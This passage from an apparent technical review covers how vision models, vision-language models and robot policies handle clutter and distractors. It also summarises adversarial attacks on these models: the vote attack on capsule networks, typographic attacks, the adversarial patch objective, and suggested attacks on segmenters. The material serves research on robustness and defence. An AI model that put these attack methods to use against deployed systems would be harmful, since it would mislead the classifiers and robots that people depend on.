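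To see what the capsules contained, the researchers trained a decoder to redraw the image from them. With one flanker, the decoder redrew the vernier poorly and sometimes with the wrong offset. With five identical flankers, it redrew both the vernier and the flankers well. Doerig and colleagues conclude that a single flanker and the vernier end up in the same capsule, which cannot represent both. With five squares, many lower capsules give matching predictions of a group of squares, so routing sends the squares to their own capsule and leaves the vernier in another.

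Even the networks' mistakes fit this account. In a few alternating arrangements, the networks' accuracy recovered, although people's does not. The redrawn images suggest that the networks confused two of the shapes, such as diamonds and stars, and grouped them all as stars.

### Grouping or recurrence

Routing is a loop, so the recovery might have come from repeated processing of any kind. To check this, Doerig and colleagues replaced the capsule layers with three alternatives that had the same number of units:

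- a fully connected feedforward layer
- a fully connected layer with *lateral recurrence*, in which the units also pass signals to one another
- a fully connected layer with *top-down recurrence*, which sends signals back to the layer below

The two recurrent networks ran for as many rounds as the capsule networks. All three alternatives learned the training tasks, but none showed uncrowding, so recurrence alone, at least in these forms, was not enough to produce it.

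However, some of the capsule networks' advantage may come from how the vernier's offset was decoded. In the capsule networks, the decoder read only the vernier capsule. The other networks have no known group of units for the vernier, so their decoder had to read the whole last layer. The work on SigLIP showed that reading from the right place can recover a target that a broader readout loses.

A second experiment, run first on people and then on capsule networks, kept the networks' readout the same and varied only the number of routing rounds. Five observers judged a vernier 5 degrees to the side of the fixation point, between two vertical lines or two drawn cuboids. The inner edges of the cuboids were the same two lines, so a model that pools only the nearest contours would predict equal interference from both. Doerig and colleagues then trained capsule networks on verniers, lines, cuboids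 and scrambled cuboids, using eight rounds of routing, and tested them with one to eight rounds.

| | People | Capsule networks |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Display time, 20 to 640 milliseconds | Routing rounds, 1 to 8 |
| Cuboid flankers | Interference up to about 100 milliseconds, then improvement | Errors fell with more rounds |
| Line flankers | No improvement with time | Little improvement with more rounds |
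| Number tested | 5 | 43 |

Because the readout did not change, the extra rounds of routing must have caused the improvement with cuboids. Using fewer rounds than in training could make any capsule network less accurate, but that alone would not explain why accuracy improved so much less with lines. This is probably because the lines group with the vernier itself and further routing cannot separate them. The results match those for people only in direction, since nobody knows how many milliseconds correspond to a routing round. The researchers trained seven more networks but left them out because their accuracy was close to perfect or close to chance with both kinds of flanker.

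The networks also learned the grouping they needed, that identical shapes belong together, because every group in their training data consisted of identical shapes. Doerig and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that capsule networks explain uncrowding when they have suitable prior knowledge. The researchers could not test whether a network would learn such groups from photographs, because routing required too much computation to train on ImageNet. Two years later, *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) still described capsule networks as hard to extend to datasets of that size.

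### Slot attention

A higher capsule specialises in one kind of object, so a network needs a capsule for every kind it should separate. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) instead uses *slots*, which are vectors that can each represent any object.

A convolutional network first turns the image into a set of feature vectors, and the slots start as random vectors. In each round, the slots supply the queries and the image features supply the keys and values. This resembles the attention in a transformer, except that softmax runs over the slots instead of the image features. Each feature's weights across the slots therefore sum to 1, so the slots compete for it. If a feature's scores for two slots are 2 and 0, the first slot gets 88 per cent of its weight. A small learned network then updates each slot using that slot's weighted average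 of the values. Locatello and colleagues used three rounds.

The network can learn to do this without labels. Each slot reconstructs part of the image, and training reduces the difference between the combined reconstruction and the original. All slots share the same parameters, so users can add slots after training for scenes with more objects.

The researchers measured the grouping with the *adjusted Rand index*, which compares the network's groups with the true objects. A perfect match scores 100, and random groups score about 0. Slot attention scored 98.8 on rendered scenes with up to six plain solids. A version with an ordinary network in place of the slot mechanism scored 60.4. These scenes contain several objects but little visual clutter. The other task was to predict the properties of each object, and neither task involved an attack.

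### Oscillator networks

Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, group features by synchronising them. Their method comes from the Kuramoto model, a physical model of coupled oscillators. If θᵢ is the angle of oscillator i, its speed of rotation is

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ),

where ωᵢ is the speed at which it would rotate alone. A positive connection Jᵢⱼ pulls two oscillators towards the same angle, and a negative one pushes them towards opposite angles. Take two oscillators at 0 and 90 degrees, with J = 1 in both directions and no rotation of their own. In a step of 0.1 time units, each moves about 5.7 degrees towards the other, and the gap shrinks to 78.5 degrees.

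In the network, each oscillator is a vector of length 1, usually with two or four dimensions. The update is

xᵢ ← normalise(xᵢ + γ[Ωᵢxᵢ + Proj(cᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼxⱼ)]).

Ωᵢ rotates the oscillator, cᵢ carries information from the image, and the matrices Jᵢⱼ connect the oscillator to others. Proj removes the part of the push that points along xᵢ, γ sets the step size, and normalising returns the vector to length 1. After several updates, oscillators that belong to the same object tend to align. The network does not produce an explicit list of objects, so Miyato and colleagues obtained groups by applying a separate clustering program to the final features, with the number of clusters set in advance.

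They tested the grouping on CLEVRTex, a set of rendered scenes with up to ten textured objects on textured backgrounds. In a camouflaged version, the objects and the background have similar textures. The scores below are again adjusted Rand indices, computed only on object pixels.

| Network | CLEVRTex | Camouflaged scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Original slot attention | 62.4 | 57.5 |
| A later variant of slot attention | 92.9 | 86.2 |
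| Repeated self-attention without oscillators | 76.3 | 61.9 |
| Oscillators, same number of blocks | 80.5 | 67.7 |
| Larger oscillator network with finer feature maps | 88.5 | 77.0 |

The third and fourth rows give the cleanest comparison because Miyato and colleagues built those two networks similarly. Oscillators improved grouping by about 4 points in normal scenes and 6 in camouflaged ones. Camouflage still lowered every network's score, and the best variant of slot attention stayed ahead. The original slot attention scored far lower here than its 98.8 on plain solids, so texture matters a lot.

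On photographs from the Pascal VOC collection, the oscillator network's groups overlapped the true objects by 52.0 per cent on average, compared with 47.2 per cent for DINO, a transformer trained without labels. All these tests measure how well a network separates objects, not whether it then labels the target correctly, which the flanker experiments tested.

### Noise attacks on capsule networks

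Doerig and colleagues suggested that capsule networks might also resist adversarial attacks better than ordinary networks, and some early tests had supported this idea. Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021) examined it more closely in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*. Their attacks added faint noise to the whole image and used no patch. They mainly compared ResNet-18, an ordinary 18-layer network, with a capsule network that used the same layers to produce its lower capsules. They tested both on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the main attacks changed each pixel by at most about 3 per cent of the brightness range.

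A standard attack repeatedly uses the gradient to change each pixel in the direction that increases the model's error. It reduced ResNet-18's robust accuracy to zero and the capsule network's to 17.3 per cent. But the gradient had to pass back through the capsule network's routing loop, and Gu and colleagues suspected that this prevented the attack from getting useful gradients.

Their *vote attack* avoids the routing loop. The attacker takes the plain average of all votes for each class, squashes it, and looks for noise that makes this simplified network give the wrong answer. The attacker then shows the altered image to the full network, including routing. Robust accuracy fell from 17.3 to 4.83 per cent, and from 34.8 to 8.1 per cent on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, so most of the apparent robustness had come from the weakness of the first attack.

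Adversarial training removed what was left of the advantage:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, standard attack (%) | Robust accuracy, vote attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ResNet-18 | 92.2 | 0 | – |
| Ordinary | Capsules | 92.8 | 17.3 | 4.8 |
| Adversarial | ResNet-18 | 79.5 | 43.9 | – |
| Adversarial | Capsules | 75.0 | 45.5 | 43.7 |
| Adversarial, with vote attacks included | Capsules | 76.4 | 49.6 | 44.1 |

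The stronger attack is the one that matters, and under it the two adversarially trained networks are almost equally robust, though the capsule network has lower clean accuracy. On SVHN, the capsule network was slightly less robust than ResNet-18 even when its training included vote attacks. Li and colleagues cite two other studies to support the view that capsule networks have no advantage in robustness. Gu and colleagues found a small gap between their ordinary networks, 4.8 per cent against zero, but they don't count it in favour of capsules because the capsule network has more parameters and they expect better attacks to lower its accuracy further.

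They also found that, under attack, most votes for the true class became nearly perpendicular to the capsule's output, so they contributed almost nothing. For the strongest wrong class, the supporting votes grew longer and routing gave them more weight. In the earlier example, if an attacker changes both votes for B to (2, 0), B's squashed output is (0.8, 0) and each vote for it scores 1.6, compared with 0.5 for A. One update then gives B a coupling of 0.75. Agreement among parts is good evidence for an object when the parts are independent, but an attacker can make them agree.

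Another defence redrew the image from the winning capsule and flagged the input as adversarial if the redrawn picture differed too much from the original. Gu and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, with attacks designed to fool the classifier while keeping the redrawn picture close to the original. The standard attack fooled the capsule network undetected on 78.2 per cent of images, and the vote attack did so on 86.1 per cent. The figure for an ordinary network with a similar detector was 81.2 per cent.

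### Noise attacks on oscillator networks

Miyato and colleagues reported much larger gains in robustness for oscillator networks. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 without adversarial images, then ran AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, with the same limit on noise as in the main capsule tests. Their version of AutoAttack averages gradients over repeated runs, which helps the attack when a network behaves partly at random. A convolutional oscillator network had 58.9 per cent accuracy under attack and 88.9 per cent on clean images. One that also used attention had 51.6 per cent accuracy under attack. ResNet-18 and a vision transformer both had zero accuracy under attack.

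Grouping probably did not produce this robustness. Miyato and colleagues found that two-dimensional oscillators improved robustness but harmed object discovery, scoring 44.6 on CLEVRTex compared with 80.5 for four-dimensional ones. Removing the projection step hardly changed object discovery, but it reduced the classifier's robust accuracy from 64.9 to 0.1 per cent and raised its clean accuracy from 84.6 to 89.9 per cent. The classifier also averages its final features over the whole image before choosing a label, which merges any groups it has formed.

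The projection result may mean that the step makes the network more stable, or that it makes the gradients harder to follow, as routing did in capsule networks. Averaging over repeated runs deals with randomness, but a loop can also hide gradients in other ways. A useful test would be to create adversarial images on the version without projection, where attacks almost always succeed, and show them to the full network.

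The robustness claim therefore depends on a test by the network's own designers, and no one has shown that it holds under an attack built specifically against oscillators. Caution is warranted because Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

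### What grouping could do against a patch

None of these robust accuracies applies to patches, because a network could resist faint noise and still fail against a patch. The designs allow some predictions about patches, but only an attack could confirm them.

A capsule network squashes the total of the votes for each class, whereas the cap in the 14 × 14 grid example limited each cell separately. Squashing keeps every output below 1 but doesn't change which class has the largest total. If a few patch features can produce long enough votes for a wrong class, the network still predicts that class.

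Slot attention offers a more promising limit on a patch's influence. In ordinary attention, one token from an adversarial patch can take nearly all of a query's weight, but in slot attention each token's weights across all the slots sum to 1. Suppose 60 target tokens each contribute a weight of 0.9 to a slot, and four patch tokens each contribute the maximum of 1. The target then supplies 54 of the slot's 58 units of weight, and the patch supplies about 7 per cent. Locatello and colleagues also normalise the features before computing the values, so a patch token cannot make up for its small share with an extremely large value.

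If the patch gets its own slot, the target's slot may remain intact, but the classifier could still base its answer on the patch's slot. The patch might also change the slots during the early rounds, splitting the target's tokens among several of them. The calculation also assumes that the patch affects only its own four tokens. In an encoder with large receptive fields, the patch would alter many of the target's tokens before the slots begin to compete for them.

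## Clutter in photographs and robot scenes, with and without object segmentation

Researchers have tested grouping stages mostly on drawn or rendered scenes. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) tested the effect of a distractor in photographs. They cut an elephant out of one photograph, pasted it into a picture of a living room, and ran an object detector on the result, then moved the elephant and ran the detector again.

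At some positions the detector, one of the strongest available at the time, missed the elephant, and at another it labelled the elephant a chair. It also stopped detecting a cup and a book, and changed a chair's label to couch. Some of the objects whose detections changed did not overlap with the elephant.

To measure how common this was, Rosenfeld and colleagues moved pasted objects across 29 photographs in steps of 5 pixels. At each position they paired the detector's boxes from before and after the paste, allowing only pairs with the same label. With n boxes before and n′ after, the score was

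S = (sum of the overlaps of the paired boxes) / max(n′ − 1, n),

where identical boxes have an overlap of 1, and subtracting 1 allows for the pasted object's own box. Suppose the detector first finds four objects, and after the paste finds the new object and three of the original four in exactly the same places. S is then 3/4.

| Positions counted | S below 0.5 (%) | S below 0.7 (%) | S below 0.99 (%) |
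|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6 | 31.3 | 75.6 |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any original object | 6.7 | 8.2 | 51.3 |
| Pasted object covers no original object | 4.5 | 5.0 | 22.4 |

Most of the large changes happened because the pasted object covered something. The 4.5 per cent figure is more interesting because it covers cases where the detector lost or relabelled objects that were still fully visible. The last column is less alarming than it looks, since shifting a 200-pixel box by one pixel already lowers its overlap to 0.99.

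Rosenfeld and colleagues examined one error in a different detector, YOLOv3, which had labelled a half-hidden cat as a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the cat's box did not correct the label. When they also blacked out the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat, the label became "cat". Filling the area outside the box with random noise then changed it to "dog". Background pixels inside and outside the box therefore affected the label, as expected of a network with large receptive fields.

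Some of a pasted object's effects on distant detections may come from how the detector removes overlapping boxes rather than from features. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes and keeps only the highest-scoring one in each cluster. If the pasted object lowers one box's score, the detector can keep a neighbouring box it had discarded, and that box can then displace another one further away.

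Pasting also leaves sharp edges that real photographs don't have. Rosenfeld and colleagues got similar errors when they copied an object within its own photograph, so the errors don't require strange combinations like elephants and sofas, but these copies had sharp edges too. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) largely avoids this problem by removing seals from photographs and painting realistic ice in their place. The researchers used a newer detector, YOLOv9. In some photographs, removing one seal raised the detector's confidence in another. This resembles the 2018 effect, but the paper doesn't report how often it happened.

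### Distractors in vision-language models

A *vision-language model* takes an image and a text prompt and answers in words. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before answering. In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) tested four such models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Qwen3-VL.

The source images were 4,050 ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes, each with one clear object. An image generator added one to four other objects to each photograph and left the original object unchanged. People checked the 48,600 resulting images and had 367 of them regenerated. The models then had to choose which of the nine classes best described the main object.

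The added objects differed in meaning. For a photograph of a bird, they could be:

- *aligned* with the target, such as a birdcage or a nest
- *conflicting*, meaning typical of another class, such as a tyre or a dog bowl
- *irrelevant*, such as an umbrella or a television.

Conflicting objects lowered accuracy by far the most, and adding more of them lowered it further. Aligned and irrelevant objects hardly changed accuracy, however many there were. A distractor had to suggest a different answer to do much harm, unlike in the drawn scenes, where a flanker could interfere simply by being close.

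Bae and colleagues also tested the effect of distractor size, using a separate set of images into which they pasted distractors at controlled sizes. Accuracy was 1.6 to 4.6 percentage points lower with large distractors than with small ones, depending on the model. Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell from 96.1 to 94.0 per cent.

These losses are modest, and some may not be errors of vision. For example, Qwen3-VL described both objects in a photograph of a ray with a tyre beside it, and answered "Vehicle" because the tyre was more prominent. The question asked for the "main object", so a person might hesitate too. The original photographs were also only 224 pixels wide, while the edited ones were 1,024, and Qwen3-VL was more accurate on larger images. The first distractor may therefore do more harm than a comparison with the originals suggests. The size difference doesn't affect comparisons between one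 and four distractors.

Bae and colleagues also used another language model to list the visual details in each written chain of reasoning and mark which ones belonged to distractors. Accuracy was above 97 per cent when fewer than 20 per cent of the details belonged to distractors, and close to zero when more than half did. This alone is weak evidence that mentioning distractors causes errors, because a model that is about to answer "dog" will naturally mention the dog bowl. So they stopped the final answer from attending directly to the words about distractors, and accuracy rose. Blocking the words about the target lowered it.

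Longer reasoning did not solve the problem. Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model, was less accurate with a high reasoning budget than with a low one. In a second set of tests, which used geometry problems, Bae and colleagues compared distracting figures in the image with distracting sentences in the prompt. Increasing the distracting sentences from one to four lengthened Qwen3-VL's reasoning from 2,558 to 3,181 words on average, mostly in passages that discussed the distractors. Extra figures lowered accuracy without lengthening the reasoning. Only about a quarter of the reasoning chains mentioned these figures, so a user reading them would often find no sign of what went wrong.

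### Written words as distractors

A *typographic attack* puts a misleading word on or near the target, such as a handwritten label naming something else. It is best known from CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions and so learns to link written words with the things they name. The attacker chooses the word deliberately but does not optimise anything, so the word counts as a distractor rather than an adversarial patch.

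To test this, Bae and colleagues printed the names of wrong classes on the same 4,050 photographs, making eight versions of each, one for each wrong class. Accuracy fell, but the effect was less clear than in the geometry problems, where they placed handwritten formulas around the figure. In both cases the writing acted like an added object, lowering accuracy without making the reasoning much longer. The same kind of content did lengthen the reasoning when it was in the prompt.

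To defend against distractors in general, Bae and colleagues prompted the model to identify the main object first and to "base your reasoning only on that object's own visual attributes". This raised accuracy on the photographs with distractors by 0.5 to 1.2 points. The prompt included a warning about surrounding objects but not about writing.

A prompt telling the model to ignore an object's surroundings was also tested on Waterbirds, a set of images in which cut-out water birds and land birds appear on backgrounds of water or land. Without the prompt, Qwen3-VL was right on 93.6 per cent of birds with a matching background and 76.4 per cent of those with a mismatched one. The prompt raised accuracy on the mismatched images by 1.8 to 4.0 points across the four models. GLM-4.1V's mismatched score rose from 80.7 to 84.7 per cent, but its matched score fell from 94.4 to 92.9. Overall accuracy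 rose by no more than 1 point for any model, so the prompt removes only a small part of the background's effect.

### Segmenting first, then classifying

Object segmentation can remove the surroundings before the classifier receives the image. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested a simple version that needs no extra training:

1. A segmentation network proposes a mask for every object in the image. The system throws out masks that are tiny, that consist of more than 30 separate pieces, or that cover most of the image's corners and edge midpoints and so probably show background.
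2. For each remaining mask, the system paints all other pixels grey, cuts out a square around the object and enlarges it.
3. A classifier, usually CLIP, labels each of these crops separately.
4. A selection rule chooses one crop, and its label becomes the answer.

The last step is the difficult one, and Rubinstein and colleagues used two rules for it. The first needs no label. Five versions of CLIP classify every crop, and the rule picks the crop with the lowest average *entropy*. Entropy is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one class, so this is the crop the models are most certain about. The second rule picks the crop with the highest probability for the *correct* class. It can't be used in practice because it requires the answer, but it shows how well the system would do if selection were nearly perfect.

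The system was tested on images with misleading backgrounds. In UrbanCars, for example, a city car may appear in the countryside next to a cow. ImageNet-9 puts objects on backgrounds from other classes, and ImageNet-D has generated pictures of objects in odd places, such as plates in a swimming pool. The results below are for one large CLIP model. For Waterbirds and UrbanCars, they show accuracy on the combination of object and background where it was lowest.

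| Dataset | Whole image (%) | Slot-based masks, chosen without the label (%) | Segmentation masks, chosen without the label (%) | Segmentation masks, chosen with the label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.6 | 83.8 | 86.8 | 96.0 |
| UrbanCars | 87.2 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 100.0 |
| ImageNet-9 | 91.9 | 84.0 | 88.6 | 95.2 |
| ImageNet-D | 17.6 | 52.4 | 60.4 | 68.0 |

The paper's headline results come from the last column. The results that matter for a working system are in the column before it, and they are less impressive. On ImageNet-D, the masks still help greatly, even compared with the 23.5 per cent that the paper gives for CLIP in another table. On ImageNet-9, however, masking lowered CLIP's accuracy from 91.9 to 88.6 per cent.

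Most of the difference between the last two columns comes from how the crop is chosen. On Waterbirds, when Rubinstein and colleagues used the label to choose the crop, accuracy was 96.0 per cent, close to the 96.7 per cent they got with the true outlines of the birds, so the masks themselves were good enough. When they instead chose the crop with the highest class probability, accuracy fell to 78.6 per cent, worse than with no masking, because a classifier can assign a very high probability to a piece of background.

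Picking out the object gets harder as the number of candidate crops grows. In a separate test on ImageNet, the entropy rule ranked a random object crop above a random background crop about 90 per cent of the time. But an image can yield many background crops, and the object crop has to rank above all of them. With ten background crops and independent errors, it would come first in only 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, of images. Real crops are not independent, so this figure is only an illustration.

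Rubinstein and colleagues also compared segmentation networks with models based on slot attention. On rendered scenes with 11 to 23 objects, the segmentation network's masks overlapped the true objects by 63.8 per cent on average, compared with 29.9 per cent for FT-Dinosaur, the best slot-based model tested. FT-Dinosaur's masks also led to lower or equal accuracy in every row of the table above. However, the segmentation network was trained on images in which people had outlined the objects, while slot-based models learn to separate objects without such outlines. The comparison therefore shows which masks are more useful today, but not whether slots are a worse mechanism.

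Removing the background can also show how much it was reducing accuracy. CounterAnimal contains photographs of animals in common settings, such as polar bears on snow, and in rare ones, such as polar bears on dirt. CLIP was 15.0 points less accurate in the rare settings. After Rubinstein and colleagues removed the backgrounds, using the label to select the crops, the gap was still 8.5 points. More than half of the original gap therefore probably comes from the animals in the rare settings being harder to recognise, rather than from the backgrounds.

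### Changing the training images instead

A system that segments every image must run a second network each time, and it fails when that network fails. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) uses segmentation only during training. Roder and Schweighofer roughly marked the birds in 287 Waterbirds images and trained a small network to find the birds in the rest. They then filled the holes the birds left in the backgrounds and pasted birds onto backgrounds at random. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the new images needed no masks after training.

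In the harder version of the test, the original training images showed water birds only on water and land birds only on land. Ordinary training gave 33.4 per cent accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, while training on swapped backgrounds gave 92.2 per cent. Qwen3-VL, which had no training on this task but was instructed to ignore the background, got 70.6 per cent.

Roder and Schweighofer report 31.5 per cent for CLIP, while Rubinstein and colleagues report 83.6 per cent. The wording of the classes may explain some of the difference, since Rubinstein and colleagues matched each image with the names of individual bird species and then sorted these into land and water birds. A score for CLIP on this dataset means little unless the prompts are also given.

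### When the background helps

Blanking the background makes sense when it misleads a classifier more often than it helps, as it does by design in Waterbirds. In most photographs, though, an object's surroundings are good evidence of what it is. Taesiri and colleagues, cited by Janouskova and her co-authors, trained one classifier on objects and another on backgrounds. The background classifier was right on nearly 75 per cent of the images that the object classifier got wrong.

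Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, therefore keep both sources of evidence. A detector proposes boxes around possible objects and gives each an *objectness* score w, which estimates how likely the box is to contain a whole object of any kind. The classifier labels each crop with some confidence p, and the system selects the crop with the highest product w · p. It also classifies the whole image, with confidence p_F. If w₁ is the highest objectness score in the image, the system uses the crop's label when

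w · p > w₁ · p_F

and the whole image's label otherwise.

Suppose a photograph shows a cheetah on snow. The model labels the whole image "snow leopard" with a confidence of 0.6, and the best box has an objectness of 0.8, so the right-hand side is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If the model labels the crop from that box "cheetah" with a confidence of 0.7, the product is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the system answers "cheetah". If the crop came from a box with an objectness of only 0.5, the product would be 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and the system would answer "snow leopard".

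The table shows accuracy for SigLIP 2 and for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The background usually helps in the first two test sets and is unhelpful or misleading in the others.

| Test set | ConvNeXt: whole / crop / combined (%) | SigLIP 2: whole / crop / combined (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4 / 82.2 / 83.4 | 82.1 / 77.2 / 82.4 |
| Hard ImageNet (objects closely tied to their settings) | 81.3 / 76.4 / 81.3 | 74.4 / 57.3 / 73.1 |
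| CounterAnimal, rare settings | 71.6 / 77.6 / 77.7 | 82.4 / 83.0 / 84.3 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that classifiers often get wrong) | 10.4 / 30.0 / 25.6 | 60.9 / 64.6 / 65.9 |
| ObjectNet (unusual backgrounds and angles) | 25.7 / 39.3 / 37.9 | 60.7 / 59.4 / 64.0 |

The objection to cropping holds for SigLIP 2, which lost 5 points on ImageNet and 17 on Hard ImageNet when it received only the crop. Combining the two predictions recovered nearly all of this loss and kept most of the benefit on the other datasets. Combining predictions is therefore a better default for a general-purpose classifier than blanking the background.

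Finding the object accounts for only part of the improvement. Janouskova and colleagues attribute some of it to averaging out the errors of two predictions. They also found that cropping each image to its centre, without looking for an object, raised ConvNeXt's accuracy on ObjectNet from 25.7 to 37.5 per cent, nearly as much as the detector did. On ImageNet-A the same crop gave only 13.8 per cent, so the detector made a real difference there.

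Locating the object is again the weak point. The small loss on Hard ImageNet became a gain when Janouskova and colleagues gave the detector the true label to search for. Their earlier paper, *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2024), used true labels for all its ImageNet results, so the newer method is a fairer test of what a real system could do.

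The rule for combining the predictions can also fail when the background is strongly misleading. On Spawrious, a set of generated dog pictures in which every breed changes its setting between training and testing, ConvNeXt scored 37.9 per cent on whole images and, when trained on crops, 94.3 per cent on crops. Combining the two scored 83.0 per cent, because the whole-image classifier was often confident in its wrong answer. With fungi, cropping lowered accuracy. BioCLIP, a model for biological images, recognised 18.6 per cent of species from whole images but only 13.6 per cent from crops. Cropping removes useful information, since many fungi grow only in particular surroundings, but the detector was also worse at locating mushrooms.

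### Clearing the scene for a robot

The same trade-off between removing clutter and keeping context applies to robot policies, where a wrong choice can make the robot pick up the wrong object. *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (Song, Kodagoda and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for *vision-language-action models*, which turn a camera image and an instruction into movements of a robot arm. The system edits the image before the policy receives it.

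For the instruction "put spoon on towel", the system marks the spoon, the towel and the robot arm as things to keep. A segmentation network, SAM 3, searches for the spoon and towel, and separately for objects on a list of likely clutter, such as forks, knives and spatulas. Another network then paints over the clutter with a plausible table surface. The system prepares this clean background once, from the first frame, and blends it into each later frame.

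SAM 3 searches for each word separately, so it may mark a spatula as a spoon. To catch this, the system takes each candidate's confidence as a spoon, c, and subtracts its highest confidence as any kind of clutter to get a difference, g. The candidate's score is (1 + g) · c. In the paper's example, a spatula gets 0.6 as a spoon and 0.9 as a spatula, so g is −0.3 and the score is 0.42. A real spoon with 0.7 as a spoon and 0.3 as a fork would have a g of 0.4 and a score of 0.98. The system keeps only the candidate with the highest score.

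Song and colleagues tested two robot policies, π₀ and GR00T, in a simulator with 0 to 18 distractors on the table and 200 attempts per condition. In the spoon task with 18 easily confused objects, π₀ succeeded in 43.0 per cent of attempts with the original images and 77.5 per cent with the edited ones. The advantage of editing grew with the number of distractors.

Removing parts of the system showed what the gain depended on:

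- Without the check for false spoons, success fell to 65.0 per cent, because the system sometimes painted over the real spoon.
- With a flat average colour in place of a realistic table surface, it fell to 56.5 per cent.
- Without the step that keeps the robot arm visible, it fell to 73.0 per cent.

The flat colour did more damage than leaving out the check. Song and colleagues compare the resulting blocks of colour to adversarial patches, but nobody had optimised the blocks, which were just unfamiliar to the policy. Rubinstein and colleagues used plain grey without obvious trouble, so how much the fill matters seems to depend on the model that receives the image.

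A finer-grained test used distractors of the same kind as the target but with different properties, and the instruction specified the spoon with the green handle. With four such distractors, π₀ succeeded in 57 per cent of attempts without the edited image and 73 per cent with it. With one distractor, π₀ succeeded less often with the edited image (69 per cent) than without it (74 per cent), but a 5-point difference could easily arise by chance in 200 attempts.

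In the second task, putting a carrot on a plate, the policies consistently succeeded less often when the clutter was edited out of the images. They also did slightly better with a moderate number of objects on the table than with none. Song and colleagues suggest that the policies learned from scenes full of objects and use those objects as reference points, and that painting over them sometimes distorts the scene. Their experiments do not separate the two explanations. Either way, a system like this needs testing on each task before anyone relies on it.

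All of this took place in a simulator, which supplied the exact outline of the robot arm. The method also assumes that nobody moves the clutter after the first frame. It adds about 5 seconds at the start and lengthens each step from 317 to 421 milliseconds.

### If someone attacks the segmenter

Accuracy on cluttered scenes estimates how often a system errs when nobody has arranged the scene to fool it. In these studies, errors are more common when a distractor is large, when it suggests a plausible wrong answer, or when the system isolates the wrong object. If the segmenter fails on one image in a thousand, average accuracy barely changes, but an attacker can search for a pattern that causes the same failure every time.

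None of these experiments included such a search, but it might succeed by exploiting the selection rules. The entropy rule picks the crop that the classifiers are most certain about, and an attacker can optimise a patch to produce that certainty. In the earlier example with a 14 × 14 grid, a patch in the background had to outscore the target's 120 points. If the segmenter outlines the patch as an object and the rule selects it, the system paints the target grey, and the patch no longer has to outscore it. Weighting by objectness would help only if the attacker could not raise the objectness score as well.

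In the robot setup, a pattern on the spoon's handle might make SAM 3 more confident that the spoon is a spatula. The system could then paint the spoon out of the scene, and the spoon would stay missing for the whole attempt because the system reuses the background from the first frame.

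## Attack experiments on undefended models

An attacker may design a patch for one photograph or for any photograph, with or without access to the model's gradients. These conditions affect how large the patch must be and where it works.

### The patch objective

The toaster sticker that overrode a banana was the solution to an optimisation problem. Brown and colleagues searched for the patch p̂ given by

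p̂ = arg max_p E_{x∼X, t∼T, l∼L} [log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))].

The terms are:

- ŷ is the class the attacker wants, such as "toaster".
- x is an image from a training set X.
- t is a random transformation of the patch, such as a rotation or a change of size, and T is the range of transformations allowed.
- l is a random position in the image, and L is the range of positions allowed.
- A(p, x, l, t) is the image that results from transforming the patch p and pasting it over x at position l.
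- Pr(ŷ | ...) is the probability the network gives to ŷ for that image.
- E is the average over images, transformations and positions, and arg max_p picks the patch with the highest average.

Because the attacker can't try every combination, each step of the search draws a few at random, computes how changing each pixel of the patch would affect the result, and adjusts the pixels slightly.

The logarithm penalises complete failures. Suppose one patch gets a probability of 0.5 in each of two images, while another gets 0.99 in the first and 0.01 in the second. Both average 0.5, but their average logarithms are −0.69 and −2.31, so the search selects the patch that works moderately well in both.

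This is also why the patch works on images not used in the search. A pattern that relied on the background of one photograph would score badly on the others, so the search keeps features that raise the "toaster" score against almost any background. The resulting patch is called *universal*, unlike an *image-specific* patch, which only has to work in one picture.

A patch must be larger if it has to work on any image and at any position. Brown and colleagues tested each patch size on 400 new images, placing the patches at random positions. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) report in *LaVAN* that those patches had to cover about 10 per cent of the image to succeed about 90 per cent of the time, even when the attacker had full access to the network. Patches disguised as a tie-dye peace sign needed to cover about 35 per cent of the image.

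### Patches for a single image

Karmon and colleagues used much smaller patches, 42 × 42 pixels in a 299 × 299 image, or 2 per cent of the area. They placed them near the corners to avoid covering the main object. They optimised the patches to raise the score of the chosen class and lower the score of whichever class the model currently scored highest.

The first experiment used a separate patch for each of about 100 combinations of image, target class and position. Inception v3 misclassified the image in 98 per cent of cases. It ranked the target class first in 91 per cent and gave it at least 90 per cent confidence in 79 per cent. The patches could contain pixel values brighter than white or darker than black, which no printer can reproduce.

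The patches were also fragile. Moving one by a single pixel restored the original label with high confidence. A patch also failed when moved to another photograph, unless a border of the original photograph came with it. The search had apparently fitted the pattern to the exact pixels around it.

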